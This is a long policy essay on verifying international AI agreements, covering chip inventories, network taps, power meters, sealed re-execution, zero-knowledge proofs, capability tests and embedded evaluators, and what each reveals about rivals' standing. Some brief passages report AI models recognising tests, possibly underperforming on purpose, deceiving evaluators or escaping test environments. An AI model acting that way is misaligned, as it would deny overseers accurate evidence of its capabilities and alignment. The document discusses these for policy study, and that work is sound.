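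Some parts of a nuclear force can change much faster than others. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks and add several hundred warheads to its submarines in many months, while putting missiles back into 50 empty silos would take several years. This is why New START limited empty launchers as well as full ones. In a data centre, the building and power supply change more slowly, like the silos, while the chips can change faster, like the warheads. A declaration of sites and power capacity would therefore probably stay accurate for longer than a count of chips, though it would reveal less about what the state could do today.

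A chip count would need updating every few months to be useful for checking compliance. A rival would then see both the total and how fast it was rising, and the growth rate may be a better guide than the total to who will be ahead next year. SALT II's figures revealed much less about growth because most of them hardly changed.

Rapid change makes old figures less sensitive, so a state could release its exact numbers after a delay. If its computing power doubled every nine months, a count released a year late would be only about 40% of the current total. But a rival with several years of such counts could estimate the current total from the trend, so the delay would mainly hide sudden changes in the growth rate.

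Broad ranges like those in the chemical convention would hide more. If each range covered a tenfold increase, the same country would take about two and a half years to cross one, and its declarations would be identical until it did. The rival would learn the country's total precisely only when the country moved into a higher range, because the total would then be close to that range's lower limit.

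## What checks on chips and training runs give away

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments hide a plant's exact output by reporting a range. Many engineers who work on AI verification hope to hide more. In their designs, equipment inspects a state's chips and training runs and reports to the other side only whether the state has complied. Lawfare, a US outlet on national security law, has published an optimistic argument for this approach. One party would run agreed code on its private data, and the other would see only the result but could be sure it was genuine. The United States and China could then check each other's compliance without revealing their secrets.

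How well this would hide a state's standing depends on the check.

| Check | What it can prove | What a rival learns about standing | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory and location reports | How many declared chips there are, and where | Most of what there is to know about compute | Inspectors can count now; location reports need trusted chips |
| Limits on links between chips | That a group of chips can't easily train a large model | How many groups there are | Proposed; weaker if training can tolerate slow links |
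| Power meters | Roughly how much work the chips did | The cluster's size and how busy it is | Meters exist; turning power into FLOP is uncertain |
| Network taps | That the state hasn't altered its records of traffic | How many taps the site needs | Simulated in software, not yet tested in hardware |
| Re-running samples | That declared work was what the state said it was | Which type of chip did the work | Possible in controlled conditions; untried between rivals |
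| Secure hardware | Which program a chip ran | How many chips signed a report | On sale, but not ready for treaty use |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | That a run obeyed a rule | Only that it obeyed | Too costly for large models |

Baker and colleagues think that security features built into chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters could each verify compliance alone if engineers developed them fully. They would also use whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Governments could use these human sources soonest, but it is unclear how well they would work against a state whose staff were loyal or good at lying. The technical checks are further off, and a determined state could probably evade them until researchers solve many problems. *Verification for International AI Governance* judges that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could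 after five years of serious effort.

### Counting chips and slowing the links between them

An inventory of a state's chips shows its standing in compute almost directly, and location reports reveal more. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, which the chip signs with its own secret key and returns. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second shows that the chip is less than 150 km away. But whoever collects the signed replies can also count the chips. Equipment that both sides trusted could instead collect the replies and report only whether every registered chip was at a permitted site.

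*Verification for International AI Governance* cautiously assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. Monitors would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, and the inventory would include much more of a country's computing.

Limits on the links between chips would let a state keep many chips but make them hard to use for training. During training, chips constantly exchange their adjustments to the model's weights. Answering customers needs much less communication, because each group of chips can hold its own copy of the model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) look for ways to give one party more confidence that another is complying. They have explored using network equipment to keep links slow enough that they suit only some kinds of work, according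 to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

Training a model across several groups of chips can require a much faster link than serving customers does. Suppose a group of 1,000 chips serves customers, and each chip produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At about 200 bytes per token, including packaging, the group needs a link of 3.2 gigabits per second to send its answers. If the state tried to train a model with a trillion weights across several such groups, using two bytes for each adjustment, sending one full set of adjustments over the same link would take about 83 minutes. A run with 10,000 rounds of adjustments would need 19 months just to send them.

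If every state accepts the same limit, complying with it doesn't reveal who is ahead. Inspectors would still see how many groups of chips there were, because they would have to examine the wiring. Compliance would also prove much less if training could be spread out as easily as *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes, because developers would then have less need for fast links.

Power meter readings give a rough upper limit on how much work a cluster has done. Baker and colleagues propose comparing this limit with the work the state has declared, to check for undeclared work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how tight the limit can be. A verifier can calculate a first limit from the meter reading and the number format the state says it used, then tighten it by re-running some of the declared work on its own machines and measuring the energy. But energy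 use also depends on the chip, its firmware and its cooling, and the verifier's machines will not match the monitored site exactly. The meter also records how hard the cluster is working at every moment, which would be very useful to a rival, so the state would want the readings to go into a sealed device that reported only a mismatch.

### Recording traffic and re-running samples

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, combines several of these checks in one system. It is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that favours strict limits on AI development. The system would work as follows:

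1. Taps on the network cables copy everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. They turn the data into hashes, the short codes that fix a hidden record, and send only the hashes to the other side.
2. The state keeps the original data, along with a list of what each stretch of traffic was for.
3. The other side picks some of the hashes at random. The state feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre.
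4. Some of these computers belong to one side and some to the other. Each side's computers separately re-run the work, check that it gives the recorded output, and check that it obeys the rules.
5. If the two sides' computers agree, the result goes out to both governments. Normally it lists only the hashes that passed.

Cankaya's system doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope, so Cankaya advises against building a complex processor that both countries would trust. His system relies on simple optical parts, such as glass splitters that send the same light down two fibres. The monitored state can use these to watch everything the taps send out, and can compute the hashes itself to confirm that nothing else is leaving.

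Cankaya aims for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, which he wrote with four colleagues, estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration tap in a few months. So far they have only simulated it in software, at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They point out that other devices already do similar jobs at that speed, but nobody has tested the whole design in hardware.

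Random checks would work well at a monitored cluster. If a state misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were. A forbidden training run would be easier to find, because a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 8% of what the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier declaration could do in a year. If each record stood for the same amount of work, 36 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one record from the run. A lower chance might be enough if the penalty was heavy, since Cankaya expects a state that wants to cheat in secret to be deterred when the expected loss from exposure exceeds the gain.

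These odds depend on re-running the work exactly. Chips can give slightly different results when they round numbers in a different order, and a state could blame this for a mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a June 2026 paper in MIRI's list of publications, reports that software can predict and reproduce the rounding. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has also released software that makes a frontier model's calculations repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. Until operators adopt such methods, a state could still hide some data in the ordinary outputs of a large cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* describes this as the main remaining weakness of the taps. The taps also monitor only the traffic in and out of a cluster, and can't find a cluster that has no taps.

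### Chips that report on themselves, and proofs of training

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or change it, and signs a statement identifying the program that ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers Nvidia's version, introduced with the H100, the most relevant to an AI agreement because the sealed area is on the AI chip itself. It says the approach still needs more research and development. It also cites an earlier assessment that nobody could yet use this method to check a workload in detail without seeing the customer's code or data.

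The United States and China would have particular trouble relying on statements signed by chips. China would have to trust a chip designed in California, and the United States would have to trust that Chinese engineers with physical access to the chip had not tampered with it. Signed statements could also identify individual chips, so a rival that collected them would gradually build an inventory of the other side's chips. A state could combine its chips' statements into a single report, but the other side would then need a reason to trust whoever combined them.

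A zero-knowledge proof of training would give away the least. The state would commit to its records and prove that the run had stayed within a limit, without anyone else learning the run's size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation needed to produce such proofs with existing systems as prohibitive for large models. The paper discusses only proofs about a finished model's answers, and a proof covering all the arithmetic in a frontier training run would presumably take far more computation. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup that could replace the sealed computers if the proofs mature.

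### Hiding the run but not the cluster

Taps and re-running together could conceal much of the earlier declaration of 100,000 chips, 40% utilisation and 90 days. The sealed computers could check the run's total computation against a limit without revealing the utilisation or duration, and the weights, data and code would never leave the building.

The number of chips is much harder to conceal. The other side has to confirm that every cable has a tap, and Cankaya expects continuous monitoring of who enters the building and which machines they touch. If each tap covered a unit of 1,000 chips, a rival that had installed 100 taps would know that the site had about 100,000 chips. A single gateway for the whole site would hide the number of units, but according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, large operators would probably need to spread the work over many devices.

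The labels on the records could also reveal quantities. Cankaya suggests the state could tell the verifier what each stretch of traffic was, to help it choose more useful samples. In his example, one label refers to request number 294,875,228. If the company numbered its requests in order, that label alone would show that it had handled almost 295 million. Using random numbers would prevent this.

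Reports of chip failures can also reveal a cluster's size, though less obviously. A monitor needs to know how often chips normally fail, because a state could pass off cheating as a fault. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates one failure for every 50,000 chip-hours, based on Meta's experience training Llama 3, or about 96 a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips. A rival that saw reports of 48 failures a day could guess that the cluster had about 100,000 chips. The sealed computers should therefore report only whether the failure rate is suspicious.

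A rival that knows the number and speed of the chips can estimate a cluster's capacity fairly closely without knowing its utilisation. If it assumed a utilisation of between 30% and 50%, it would put the example cluster's yearly capacity between 9.4 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which differ only by a factor of 1.7. But it would not know whether the state was using that capacity for one huge run, thousands of experiments or paying customers. That could be the more important secret for a government trying to guess who will have the next strong model, and these designs protect it fairly well.

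### How yes-or-no answers add up

Even a check that released only a yes or a no would reveal something each time, though at most one bit of information. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), which is about proving that a person wrote a text, shows that a useful check can't leak much less than that. If the verifier initially considers honesty and cheating equally likely, a check that passes all honest evidence and 5.8% of false evidence must reveal at least 0.81 bits. This leak is harmless in itself because it is the compliance signal, but a rival gains an advantage when it can combine several answers about the same thing.

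Suppose a rival knows only that a run lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousandfold range, and can ask whether it exceeded any threshold it likes. It does best to choose thresholds that divide the range into two equal multiples. The first is 3.16 × 10²⁶, which is about 32 times the bottom of the range and a 32nd of the top. For the earlier example, a run of 3.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP before rounding, the questions would go as follows:

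| Is the run larger than | Answer | What the rival now knows |
|---|---|---|
| 3.16 × 10²⁶? | No | 10²⁵ to 3.16 × 10²⁶ |
| 5.62 × 10²⁵? | Yes | 5.62 × 10²⁵ to 3.16 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.33 × 10²⁶? | Yes | 1.33 × 10²⁶ to 3.16 × 10²⁶ |
| 2.05 × 10²⁶? | Yes | 2.05 × 10²⁶ to 3.16 × 10²⁶ |
| 2.55 × 10²⁶? | Yes | 2.55 × 10²⁶ to 3.16 × 10²⁶ |

Five yes-or-no answers narrow a thousandfold range to one of 2⁵ = 32 parts, and the top of that part is 1000^(1/32), or about 1.24, times the bottom. Five more answers would fix the size of the run to within 0.7%.

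A sensible treaty would not let a rival choose its questions one after another like this. If the thresholds were fixed in advance, the rival would need 31 of them to get equally close. An agreement might well have three, above which a state would have to declare a run, admit monitors, or stop, respectively. If these were evenly spaced over the same range, they would place each run in one of four bands, each covering a factor of 5.6. States would also revise the thresholds over the years, and each revision would add another question about runs of the same kind.

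The timing of reports about a threshold can reveal how fast a cluster is. Suppose monitors report every day whether a run has passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the rival knows when the run started. The cluster in the example would pass the threshold on the thirtieth day, which would tell the rival its effective speed to within about 3%. With weekly reports the uncertainty would be about 25%, and with one report at the end of the 90 days the rival would learn only a minimum speed. Prompt reports are useful because they give warning, which is why Daley wants monitoring during training. The parties could keep most of that benefit by having the equipment report only runs that break the rules. A run that a state had already declared as above the threshold could then pass it without triggering a report.

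Cankaya points out that the verifier's computer could also leak information by failing on purpose. Both sides' computers have to agree before a result goes out, so a deliberate wrong answer would block it, and each such fault could leak one bit. If the computer had seen the size of a run, it could pass on the five answers in the table by choosing whether to fail on each of five occasions. He therefore proposes that the two sides agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

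*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) finds a similar problem in debates where AI systems argue over an answer to help someone check it. Even a fully accurate transcript can gradually reveal something meant to stay hidden, and breaking off the exchange can reveal more. The paper suggests limiting the length of the exchange or the precision of the answers, but says each remedy needs its own analysis because it could also make the check less accurate. An AI treaty would face the same tradeoff between secrecy and accuracy in deciding how many thresholds to have and how often to report on them.

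### What the choice of threshold reveals

A state's negotiating demands can reveal its standing before any monitoring equipment is installed. Suppose one government proposes requiring states to declare training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the other insists on 10²⁷. The simplest explanation is that the second is planning runs between the two figures and doesn't want to declare them. A rival couldn't be sure, because the second government might instead want to spare its companies paperwork or look more advanced than it is. But its position on the threshold would be easier to interpret alongside its demands about exceptions and definitions. For example, a state that wanted to exclude low-precision arithmetic from the total would probably be using a lot of it.

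The parties would again risk revealing who is ahead each time they revised the compute threshold. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed limit allows increasingly capable models. A government that suddenly asked for a much lower limit would be hinting that its laboratories had found a more efficient method. If it kept quiet to protect the secret, the limit would keep getting weaker.

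The two sides could avoid some of this by not bargaining over the threshold directly. Each could enter the range it would accept into a device both trusted, which would pick a number at random from the overlap. If one side accepted 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ and the other 2 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, the device might pick 3 × 10²⁶, and neither would see the other's range. But governments might enter misleading ranges to get a better result, and many would dislike leaving an important decision to chance. A simpler way would be to tie the threshold to the largest training run any developer had made public. This would reveal nothing new, but companies could influence the threshold by choosing what to publish.

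### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

An intelligence service would combine what it learned from a check with other sources, which the calculations so far leave out. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of when chips were available could show how reliable a country's computing is. By adding information from power use, satellite images, job advertisements, research papers and shipments of parts, analysts might work out when the next model was due. The state being checked also has to consider what better AI systems will be able to extract later from the data it hands over now.

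Daley expects the fear of such leaks to drive a feedback loop in which one state shows less and the other demands more. He argues that a technically stronger monitor could leave fewer agreements that both sides would accept, because better software would increase this fear as well as the chance of catching a cheat.

This could happen, but Daley gives no measurements. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the prospects for a deal depend on how much useful information a rival gains for each improvement in the chance of catching a cheat. If new software doubled both, the prospects would stay the same. They would get worse only if software improved faster at drawing other conclusions than at finding violations. There is some reason to expect this, because a monitor knows what violation it is looking for, while the monitored state has to worry about every conclusion a rival might draw. A government that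 can't list the risks may refuse access even if the actual leak would be small.

### Separating the signal from the rest

Daley's answer to the loop is a requirement he calls filterability. The agreement would have to keep the compliance signal technically and institutionally separate from everything else, because a promise by inspectors to ignore what they didn't need would not be enough. It would also have to let the monitored state check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. The technical body would have to say in advance what each check could reveal, and test that account against an opponent that asked repeatedly and combined the answers with other data.

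Cankaya's system meets part of this requirement, because the state can watch everything that leaves through the monitored cables and the original data stays in the state's building. The system does less to limit what inspectors see when they install and guard the equipment.

Cankaya and Daley also want different things from old records. Cankaya wants the verifier to be able to re-examine them with newer software, because a cheat would then have to evade programs that nobody had written yet. Daley wants limits on how long anyone keeps data, because future software might make unwelcome inferences possible. The conflict is smaller if the state keeps the originals and the verifier holds only hashes, but a state that had to answer questions about a five-year-old run still couldn't be certain what a new program would find. The parties could set a date after which the state may destroy the originals,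 or require both sides to approve any new program before it is used on old records.

Evidence of compliance is easier to separate from other information when the rule is narrow. To check Daley's rule, the sealed computers need only add up the work in each run. Cankaya thinks such totals are too crude for the rules he has in mind, such as allowing only approved models and banning certain uses, so he wants evidence that identifies every piece of work. Restrictions on AI research would be broader still. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 ways to check them, including search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. Some are not yet ready, and he accepts that some may prove undesirable. A reviewer who reads a laboratory's training code learns about its methods as well as its compliance, so it would be hard to limit what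 the review reveals to a yes or no.

A failed match could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya says the two sides need to agree on a series of steps for finding the cause. Each step would show the verifier more than the one before. A state could prepare by measuring how often the equipment raises false alarms and how much each investigation reveals, then deciding whether it could accept that much disclosure every year.

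A little direct evidence suggests that engineers can measure and reduce such leaks. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that did both for six bounded verification tasks, but he adds that this does not show that filtering would work for a whole agreement facing a hostile state. Limiting what each check reveals does not by itself limit what all the checks reveal together, and an intelligence service would have sources that six tasks can't represent. Daley calls it conjecture that anyone could filter the monitoring of frontier compute against a hostile state, and he expects his proposals to slow the feedback loop but not stop it.

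He suggests that governments, laboratories, chip makers and cloud companies start testing candidate systems now, to learn what the systems detect, what they leak and how quickly they give warning. In one useful trial, analysts would receive everything a verifier would get from a working cluster over several months, then estimate the cluster's size, its utilisation and the date of its next large run. A second group would make the same estimates using only public information. If the first group did no better, the checks would have given away very little that a rival did not already know.

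## Testing model capabilities without ranking the rivals

Sealed equipment can add up the FLOP in a training run and report only whether the total broke a limit. An agreement might instead forbid models that can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Checking that rule requires measuring what a model can do, so the information that shows whether a state is complying is largely the same information that shows where it stands against its rivals.

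Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts AI models with the missiles that INF inspectors told apart by their neutron emissions. A model's weights and code give no such outward sign of what it will do, so a tester has to run it and give it tasks.

### Who learns what during a test

Suppose an American laboratory has an unreleased model, and an agreement with China requires a test before anyone uses the model. The test has 40 weapons-related tasks, and the danger level is 20 correct solutions. A US government institute runs the test, and the model solves 14.

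| Stage | The laboratory learns | The institute learns | Its government learns | China learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory gives access | What kind of danger the institute is looking for | That a new model exists, and how fast it runs | That a new model exists | That a test is due, if the agreement requires notice |
| Both sides prepare the model | Which tools the institute will use | How the laboratory gets the best results from it | Little more | Nothing |
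| The model attempts the tasks | The questions, unless the institute hides them | Every answer, including near misses | How the model compares with others the institute has tested | Nothing |
| The institute reports | The score | Nothing new | The score | "14 out of 40" or "below 20" |

China learns least, but it would have to trust an American institute's result. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that, according to two former officials, officials at the US testing centre had begun answering informally to an office of the White House. Beijing would hardly treat such a body as neutral. If Chinese testers ran the test instead, they would learn everything listed in the institute's column.

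### Scores, danger levels and milestones

A model's full scores are the easiest results to interpret, but they also reveal the most. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint pre-release test, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the American company Anthropic. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. The institutes also compared it with two OpenAI models, effectively publishing a ranking that rivals would object to, even if allies may not.

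From a pass-or-fail result, China would learn only that the American model scored below 20. If its own best model had scored 17, it would not know whether it was ahead. Pass-or-fail results show which of two states is ahead only when one is above the danger level and the other is below it. Unfortunately, this is most likely when a state is close to the danger level, which is also when the agreement matters most.

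A "fail" means that the model has reached the danger level, so a rival who learns of one therefore learns that the developer has passed a milestone. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections, called ASL-3, to a model for the first time. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, evaluators had found that the model, Claude Opus 4, might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Competitors could tell roughly how capable the model was even from that uncertain finding, without seeing a score. If a state's models passed in March and failed in September, a rival could date the advance to within six months.

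An honest state can also breach a capability limit by accident, because a laboratory can calculate the FLOP in a training run beforehand but may discover a capability only once the model exists. Even then, experts may disagree about whether the model has crossed the limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low. But METR, which had private data and the company's cooperation, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Hostile governments would probably argue much longer over such an uncertain finding.

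Testing developers as a group can make it harder to tell whose model failed. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which one auditor tests several developers' models and all of them pause if any model fails. If there were ten developers and the auditor didn't name the one that failed, each of the others would have nine suspects. In an agreement between two states, a pause would tell a state whose own model had passed that its rival's had failed.

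### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A third party can also hold the full results and publish only its conclusions. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving independent evaluators inside AI laboratories the same access as an employee, and committed his company to doing so. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company considers some information, such as details of compute and training, too commercially sensitive to publish, so it shows this information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions about risk. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.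 They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

A separate METR project at Anthropic, which began before Amodei's proposal, shows what redaction can and can't hide. METR spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the full details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists some of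 what still became public:

- The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.
- The company had three recent unreleased models, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October.
- Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

The redactions hid techniques but left in a good deal about competitive standing, some of it new to outsiders. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed. A treaty monitor trying to hide who was ahead would also have to remove the pace and the dates, leaving readers with even less evidence for its verdict. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the public already has to rely on METR's judgement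 more than is ideal.

OpenAI has been more restrictive. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will test models, some of them unreleased, for signs that they could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

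Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from the evaluator Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, and chooses which staff Apollo can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot program much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the work and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. OpenAI imposed these limits on evaluators it picked itself, so it would presumably demand much tighter ones for testers working for a foreign government.

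### What the American and Chinese governments can see

The US government relies on laboratories to volunteer for testing. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework to assess the hacking abilities of advanced American models (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc, 2026). The American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress began asking why. If the centre keeps its results inside the government, rivals learn less than they did in 2024, but so do American allies and the public.

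Chinese regulators have the legal power to inspect an AI service's training data, the labels people add to that data, and its algorithms, Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express. Some services also need a security assessment and an official filing before launch. But these rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. They might therefore not cover a model that a laboratory used only internally, even though that could be the model a rival most wanted to know about. Zhao adds that releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service.

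A newer Chinese framework warns of models that deceive evaluators or escape from test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. It is only guidance, and Zhao says the current rules don't give outside evaluators a continuing role in laboratories. He also notes that Amodei's essay called for a slowdown while proposing measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Beijing would therefore have reason to ask whether Western evaluators had come to check safety or to gather intelligence.

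Both governments can learn something about their own laboratories' models, but neither has an established way to convince the other that a model is below a danger level.

### Why a rival may doubt a low score

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try. In the 2024 test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than human experts on biology research questions, but it beat them in some cases when the testers gave it specialised software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) warns that the worst behaviour a test finds is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. The report had more than 100 contributors, including researchers from Chinese and American companies, so the warning doesn't come from only one side.

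Test results depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will probably fail if it tries once, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. If a model fails 100 times in a row, testers can be about 95% confident only that its success rate is below 3%. A user with time for 1,000 attempts might still succeed.

Models can also recognise when someone is testing them. Casper and Mindermann cite an Apollo Research evaluation in which Claude 4.6 often said it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results couldn't be reliable evidence of the model's real alignment. A state that wanted to look weak might make its model underperform, or submit an older one.

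A high score is more convincing when the model has not trained on the questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a new set of 600 chemistry questions that its makers keep private for this reason.

Analysts can also get different answers from the same data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

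To make a low score believable, a state would have to let the rival's testers work as hard on the model as its own engineers could. METR says evaluators should ideally have an employee's access to code and infrastructure, including training code. But testers with that much access would learn far more than the score. The state would also have to show that it had submitted its most capable model, for example by committing to the weights produced by every large training run.

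### Sealed tests and zero-knowledge proofs

Casper and Mindermann suggest making tests double-blind, so that testers can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the questions. Both sides could load these into the kind of sealed machine proposed for checking training runs, which would report only a pass or a fail. This would work well if a program could mark the answers. But judging whether a model's instructions for making a weapon would work may require an expert or a laboratory experiment.

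*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that a zero-knowledge proof is not possible in general when a check depends on outside judgements like these. In the paper's example, a company claims to have a molecule that passes every test on a list but wants to keep its structure secret. A business partner can confirm a test result only by asking a laboratory about the molecule, which requires knowing the structure. If the partner never asks, it risks being fooled, because a company with no such molecule could pick a molecule at random, invent perfect results, and send exactly the messages an honest company would send. Allowing much more time for the check doesn't help, and neither does having a second AI system argue against the first.

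Chiesa and colleagues also propose having the laboratory digitally sign each question and result. The company can then prove that it holds a complete set of genuine passing results without showing any of them. The partner has to trust the laboratory to sign only real results and to protect its signing key. The laboratory also sees every question.

In a treaty test, the signer would be the expert who judged the model's answers. The proof would hide the answers from the rival but not from the expert, so the two states would again need a third party they both trusted. Tests that a program can mark avoid this problem in principle, though proofs about large models still take a lot of computation. Any proof also reveals the claim it establishes, so the rival would still learn that the model had scored below 20.

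### Testing safeguards instead

An agreement would reveal less about who was ahead if it required safety measures and set no limit on capability. Every developer might have to guard its models' weights, monitor how people used the models and make them refuse certain requests. Testers would try to get past these safeguards and report whether they succeeded. Weak and strong models could both pass, so a pass would reveal little about their relative capability.

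Competitors have already accepted something similar. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests on each other's models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The results compared the models' behaviour more than their capabilities. The companies tested only public models, so neither had to reveal what it would release next.

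The same safeguards would have to apply to every model. If a rule required stronger safeguards only above a certain level of danger, a state that adopted them would reveal that its models had reached that level or might have, much as Anthropic did when it applied ASL-3. A uniform rule would burden developers of harmless models, and negotiators would have to make it strict enough for the most dangerous model anyone might have.

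Testers might still learn a lot about a model's capabilities, because they can't judge whether a safeguard is adequate without knowing which capabilities it has to restrain. The rival would receive only the verdict on the safeguards. But a published failure could show criminals which models were easiest to misuse, so developers would need time to fix problems before the results were published. A rule on safeguards also leaves every state free to build more capable models, which would not satisfy a government that wanted the agreement to stop the race.

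## Whether open sources already show who is ahead

Engineers work hard to keep verification from revealing where a state stands in AI, but its rivals may already know. AI data centres are enormous, companies describe them to investors, and anyone can test a released model. If Washington and Beijing can each work out the other's position from this evidence, declaring their chips would reveal little new. They could then accept ordinary inspections and worry much less about what else the inspectors might learn.

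If public sources such as satellite images, permits, company filings and published models already showed who is ahead, that would remove much of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. A capable rival knows at least as much as anyone can estimate from these sources, because its intelligence agencies can read all of them and add what their own spies and satellites collect.

The public evidence leaves little doubt that the United States has far more AI computing power than China. It is less reliable on the size of the lead, and much less reliable on how each side uses its chips and how good its unreleased models are.

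### Estimating a data centre from its cooling

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI, a US research institute, was tracking 99 AI data centres, whose computing equipment could draw 15.7 GW between them. With cooling and other overheads that comes to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the analysts estimate what a site contains:

1. They find candidates in news reports, company announcements and satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana.
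2. They look for features that distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.
3. They count the cooling units and the fans on each one. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the heat that the fans can remove shows roughly how much power the equipment can use.
4. If nobody has reported the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying at the time.
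5. They divide the power by what each chip needs, including its share of the server, to get the number of chips. They then multiply by the chip's speed.

Analysts can check their estimates against local permits. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and their power. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling-water flow given in a permit for the building implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

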